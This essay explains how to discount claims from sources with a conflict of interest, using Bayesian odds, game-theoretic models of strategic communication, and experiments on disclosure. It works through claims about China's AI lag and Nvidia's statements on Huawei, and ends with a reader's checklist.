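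### From suspicion to odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the discount. It is easiest to use with odds, where a 50% chance is 1 to 1 and a 75% chance is 3 to 1:

odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if the claim is true / chance of the statement if it is false).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the statement is worthless as evidence, and a ratio below 1 means it counts against the claim.

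Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that China is close behind the United States. Suppose also that a chip company would say "close behind" 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so if the company says it, the reader's belief should rise only from 50% to 54%. The table gives three other cases, and all its percentages are invented.

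| What the source does | Chance if China is close | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the convenient thing | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| Has the chance to say it but doesn't | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Makes a statement against interest | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |
| Seems to speak against interest but has a hidden motive | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |

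A statement against interest is a claim that harms the person who makes it. Even when such a claim is true, people make it less often than a convenient one, which is why the third row has 60% rather than 95%. It is persuasive because people seldom make one that is false.

If a company that always warns about China publishes a long report on the subject without a warning, the omission is much stronger evidence than the warning would have been.

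The situation in the last row is common in this debate, because a statement can hurt a speaker with one audience and help with another. Chinese developers who said in January 2026 that they were falling behind may have worried their investors, but they may also have hoped that Beijing would let them buy American chips. A reader who thinks they quite likely had that hope should move to about 60%, not 86%.

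Statements against interest also lose their value when someone has gone looking for them. Suppose a campaigner asks 20 people in the industry and quotes only the one who agrees with her. If each had a 10% chance of making the damaging statement when it was false, the chance that at least one would make it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 1.14, so a reader who started at 50% should end at 53%. Before treating an insider's admission as good evidence, the reader needs to know roughly how many other insiders were asked and did not make it.

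Nobody can look up these percentages, but a source's record can help estimate them. Eric Schmidt's two statements about the American lead in 2024 were both wrong, but they carried some information because they changed in the same direction as the evidence. A speaker who gives the same warning every year, regardless of how the measurements change, has a ratio close to 1.

### Five sources or one

Several weak sources can add up if they are independent. If five companies of the first kind in the table each had their own evidence, their claims would multiply the odds by 1.19 five times, giving about 2.4 to 1, or 70%. If all five are repeating one estimate, they count as one source, and the probability stays at 54%.

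Two sources are independent if someone who already knew the truth could learn nothing from one about what the other will say. Two think tanks with different donors are not independent if both took their figure from the same leaderboard. Most real cases fall between full independence and pure repetition, so five sources of this kind should usually leave a reader between 54% and 70% confident.

An interested party can also mislead readers by quoting other people's honest work selectively. Suppose five analysts estimate Huawei's output without bias, and their errors are typically about 200,000 chips. The highest estimate will be about 230,000 chips too high on average. If a company quotes only that estimate, the bias comes entirely from its selection, since it has invented nothing and none of the analysts has a conflict of interest. A reader can remove most of this bias by looking up the other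 four estimates.

### Correcting a number

Many claims about China are numbers, which a reader can adjust for the source's past errors. If an interested source says that China is 3 months behind, and its past estimates of the gap have usually been 3 months too low, the corrected figure is 6 months.

The correction also needs a margin of error, which has to cover both the source's ordinary mistakes and doubt about the correction. In this example, if the source's errors scatter by 2.2 months around their average and that average is uncertain by 2 months, the total spread is √(2.2² + 2²), or about 3 months. The truth will then lie within 3 months of the corrected figure about two-thirds of the time.

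Now suppose an independent tester puts the lag at 7 months, with a spread of 2. The standard way to combine the two is to weight each by one divided by its spread squared:

(6/3² + 7/2²) / (1/3² + 1/2²) ≈ 6.7 months.

The combined spread is the square root of 1 / (1/3² + 1/2²), or about 1.7 months. The interested source gets 31% of the weight, and including it makes the result slightly more precise than the tester's figure alone, which has a spread of 2 months.

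Without the correction for bias, the same calculation gives 5.8 months, so widening a biased source's margin without correcting its estimate isn't enough. A plain average of 3 and 7 would give 5, which is even worse.

This method's weak point is its reliance on a source's past record. Few people have made enough dated, numerical claims about China's lag for anyone to calculate their average error, and a source that has been wrong twice in the same direction may just have been unlucky. When the record is that thin, it is safer to make a smaller correction and use a wider spread. The weights also assume that the two sources err independently.

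### Why interested sources stay vague

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much a source will reveal when its interests differ from the reader's. In their model the source knows the true value of something, and the reader acts on what the source says. They showed that the source will in effect report only a range in which the truth lies.

Suppose China's lag is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 24 months. A source wants readers to believe the lag is 3 months shorter than it really is, and readers know this but can't check its claims. The source then can't credibly report an exact number. If readers trusted the number, the source would subtract 3 months. Readers would learn to add 3 back, the source would subtract more, and soon readers would learn nothing from the reports.

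Two vague messages can survive, "close" and "far behind". Call the boundary between them *a* months. Readers who hear "close" will guess the middle of the lower range, which is *a*/2. Readers who hear "far behind" will guess (*a* + 24)/2. The boundary is stable only if a source that knows the lag is exactly *a* has no preference between the messages. That happens when the guess it would like best, *a* − 3, is halfway between the other two:

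*a* − 3 = ½ × [*a*/2 + (*a* + 24)/2].

The solution is 18 months, so "close" means 0 to 18 months and "far behind" means 18 to 24. The table repeats the calculation for other conflicts of interest and gives the most detailed message that can remain credible for each.

| How much shorter a lag the source wants readers to believe in | Ranges it can credibly report |
|---|---|
| No difference | The exact number |
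| 1 month | 0–12, 12–20 or 20–24 months |
| 3 months | 0–18 or 18–24 months |
| 6 months or more | None |

Readers therefore learn little from a message that suits the source's interest, because it covers a wide range of possibilities, while a message against that interest is fairly precise. This reasoning also leads to the rule about statements against interest.

Real speakers can often do better than this because they have reputations to protect and people can sometimes check what they say. But readers in the model know exactly what the source wants, which real readers seldom do. Still, the model suggests that phrases such as "nanoseconds behind" and "trailing far behind" may be more than careless speech, since speakers have little reason to give numbers that readers already distrust.

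### When rivals bring out the truth

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes this kind of theory from one in which a source can hide facts but can't lie about them. Test results that anyone can reproduce are close to the second case. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether, in that case, competition between interested parties reveals all the relevant information.

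"Relying on the Information of Interested Parties" (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) finds that competition between sources may not be necessary to bring out the relevant information. A reader who knows what a source wants, and what it could have published, can treat a missing result as a bad one. A developer with a mediocre score then does better to publish it than to let people assume a terrible one. When Moonshot published results on 35 tests of its own choosing, such a reader would have asked about the well-known tests that weren't on the list.

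Most people don't know what a company has left out. Milgrom and Roberts found that when readers are poorly informed or not very suspicious, competition between interested sources isn't generally enough to make up for this. It helps if the sources' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side then has a reason to publish what the other would rather hide.

Competing interests check claims about Chinese chips better than claims about Chinese models. Nvidia gains if Huawei looks strong, and supporters of export controls gain if it looks weak, so whatever the estimate, someone has a reason to attack it. But Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and many China hawks can all use the claim that Chinese models are close behind, even though they want different policies, so fewer people have a reason to look for evidence of a long lag. A reader should therefore trust the public argument about models less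 than the one about chips, and rely more on independent tests.

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to two experts who know the same facts and speak in turn. If both lean the same way, consulting both reveals no more than consulting the less biased one alone. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both helps unless both are extremists, in which case the reader learns nothing from either.

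Krishna and Morgan's result for experts who lean the same way assumes that the experts share the same evidence. It doesn't conflict with the example of the five companies that moved a reader to 70%, because each of those companies had its own evidence. Five AI companies that have read the same benchmark results and want the same law look more like Krishna and Morgan's experts.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that having more sources can leave the reader worse off when publishing a verifiable fact is costly, because each source may reveal less if it expects others to reveal more. Running a large model on hard tests is expensive, so this could happen with AI evaluations, though nobody seems to have looked for it.

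### Do readers discount enough?

Most of these results depend on readers knowing how to adjust for a conflict of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this and concluded that people discount biased advice too little even when they know about the conflict, and that disclosing the conflict can make the advice itself worse.

Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in full. The 147 participants, all students, were either advisers or estimators. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from about three feet away and guessed how much money was in it. They earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jar closely and then wrote down a suggestion for the estimator. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately, and others if the estimator guessed high. Some of the estimators whose advisers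 earned more for high guesses read a note in large type disclosing this.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict strayed only about $2.50 further from the advice than those who didn't know, and that difference could have been chance. Their errors were 30% larger, which probably wasn't chance.

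According to Cain, some advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and others may have felt free to mislead people who "had been warned".

The warned estimators' average guess of $18.14 was almost perfect, since the jars held $18.16 on average. This was partly luck, because people tended to underestimate the jars and the inflated advice cancelled this out. The problem was the wide scatter of individual guesses. Cain accepts that the underestimation was a weakness and describes a second experiment with 261 people and real house prices, which advisers could judge more accurately. Advisers with a conflict again inflated their suggestions more when they had to disclose it, and their average suggestion rose from about $236,000 to $255,000. Estimators now discounted the advice significantly, but Cain reports that disclosure had similar effects on what people earned.

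In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias because advisers had reputations to lose or their audience could punish them. Cain and Banker (2020) review these studies in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and object that the advisers often gave answers they knew to be impossible, so the audience could tell who was lying. Real advisers can usually say that they believed their advice, and often they did. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection seems fair.

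Claims about China may deserve more trust when they are specific enough to be proved wrong. A forecast of how many chips Huawei will sell by a given date can embarrass its author if it fails. A statement that China is "catching up" is too vague to carry that risk, so disclosing the speaker's interest probably does little to discourage exaggeration.

Some evidence suggests that experts discount interested sources of their own accord. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* examined medical journals whose policy changes made an author's conflict public after the author had already published another article. Other researchers then cited the earlier article less. They had presumably read both articles with some care, and few people read a company's claims about China that carefully.

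Barrios and colleagues tried to measure the discount. They described research findings to economists and to a representative sample of Americans, asked how much they trusted each one, and then revealed a conflict of interest. Trust fell by 28% on average. The size of the payment mattered little, since a consulting fee of $10,000 cut trust by 37% and a fee of $1 million cut it by 44%. Control over the evidence mattered more, with trust falling by 52% if a company supplied private data and kept the right to review the paper.

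Readers who suspect a conflict of interest have already discounted a paper by the time the conflict is confirmed. Allowing for this, Barrios and colleagues estimate that a paper with a conflict is worth 39% less to readers than the same paper without one. Someone who has always assumed that Nvidia's figures serve its business shouldn't discount them by the same amount again after reading about its lobbying.

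These numbers measure how much people discount, which isn't necessarily how much they should. Magali Eben, a competition lawyer, told ProMarket that she doesn't think there is "a solid measure for how much you discount". The interviewer began by disclosing that one of the paper's authors was his boss.

The size of the bias also depends on the method. In the medical research that Barrios and colleagues reviewed, industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report a significant result that favoured the sponsor. The odds were about 22 times higher for observational studies, which leave researchers more freedom, but the difference was much smaller for randomised trials. This is a reason to discount a company's interpretation of events in China heavily, and its result on a fixed public test much less.

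Warning readers about a source's interests may not help much once they have seen its number. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were told that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer high, or low. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A reader is therefore safer writing down an estimate before looking at the source's.

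### One claim from start to finish

Nvidia told the US government in 2025 that Huawei had "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". The claim had no date, so no evidence could ever count against it. To test it, a reader has to supply a date, for example by taking the claim to mean that by 2026 Huawei could provide most of the computing power that AI developers around the world want to buy. Nvidia might object to that wording.

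Nvidia's claim helped its case for selling in China, so the company would probably have said much the same if the claim were false. With the percentages used earlier, Nvidia would make the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. A reader who starts at even odds, which is generous to Nvidia, would then be 54% confident in the claim.

The think tanks, consultants and banks that Nvidia cited support its chip counts, but a reader who later finds the same figures in those sources' reports should count them only once. These sources provide almost no support for the 54% figure, because a chip count doesn't measure global demand.

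According to Epoch AI, which doesn't sell chips, Huawei had about 3% of the world's AI chip sales by computing power in early 2026. Suppose there was a 10% chance of seeing a share that small if Huawei could satisfy global demand, and a 90% chance if it couldn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1/9, and the probability that Huawei could satisfy global demand falls from 54% to about 12%.

A defender of Nvidia could argue that 10% is too low, because Huawei might have the capacity but keep its chips for Chinese customers, or because foreign buyers might fear trouble with Washington. The table therefore also includes a case with a higher figure and one with a reader who trusts Nvidia much more.

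| | 10% chance of such low sales if the claim is true | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's statement discounted (ratio 1.19) | 12% | 28% |
| Nvidia's statement largely trusted (ratio 3) | 25% | 50% |

A reader has to trust Nvidia and also excuse Huawei's low sales just to stay at even odds.

Nvidia's own forecast also counts against its claim. A million Huawei chips would have had only about 7% of the computing power of Nvidia's output in 2025. Nvidia had no reason to understate Huawei's capacity, so the figure is a rough upper limit. Even if it is exaggerated, it is useful because it is still too low to support Nvidia's claim. But the forecast and Epoch's measurement both reflect how little Huawei can make, so multiplying the odds by 1/9 a second time would double-count that evidence. The forecast mainly suggests that the 28% in the table is too high.

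The measurements therefore indicate that the claim is probably false. Nvidia's motive contributed little to this conclusion, because it only made the company's statement weak evidence. The measurements are much less informative about whether Huawei will take over the Chinese market. That question needs a separate calculation, and the result would be more favorable to Nvidia.

The result should also affect how a reader treats Nvidia's next claim about Huawei. Gregory Allen, the expert on chip controls, told The Wire China that Nvidia had "really damaged their credibility on Capitol Hill". He supports the controls, so he may want this to be true, and his remark isn't evidence of what members of Congress think. One exaggerated claim justifies lowering the ratio only a little, because Nvidia's figures about its own sales and products may still be reliable.

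### The same discount for both sides

This method is easy to abuse, because every percentage in it is a judgement. Suppose two equally good sources disagree. One says China is close behind, which the reader gives a ratio of 3, and the other says it isn't, which gets a ratio of 1/3. A fair reader who starts at 50% multiplies the two ratios and stays at 50%. A reader who dislikes the second source and weakens its ratio to 1/1.2 ends at 71%. A reader with the opposite loyalties, who weakens the first source's ratio to 1.2 instead, ends at 29%. Both have seen the same evidence, and each can give a respectable reason for the discount.

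The survey by Barrios and colleagues suggests that how much people discount an interested source depends partly on who they are. Democrats' trust in Republican authors varied a good deal, as did Republicans' trust in Democratic ones. Economists who specialised in competition between companies were less troubled than financial economists by an expert witness who wrote about competition law, but more suspicious of a consultant who wrote about a trading strategy. Both groups may have known their own field well enough to judge the work itself, but Barrios and colleagues think it more likely that people find it hard to believe that close colleagues are biased.

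Readers who worry about AI risk may find it easier to discount Nvidia than Anthropic, and readers who dislike regulation may find the opposite. Readers can test for this by imagining the same statement, with the same evidence, from a company on the other side. If the discount changes, part of it came from their own preferences.

### A checklist

1. Write the claim down with a measure and a date. If the source gave neither, trust it less.
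2. Make your own rough estimate before you look at the source's number.
3. Ask what the source gains, and how likely it was to say the same thing if the claim were false.
4. Check its earlier claims. If they usually missed in one direction, correct the new one and widen the margin of error.
5. Trace each figure to where it started, and count each origin once.
6. Look for statements against interest, but ask who else was listening and how many people said nothing of the kind.
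7. Find a measurement, or a source that wants the opposite conclusion.
8. Do the same with a source you like.
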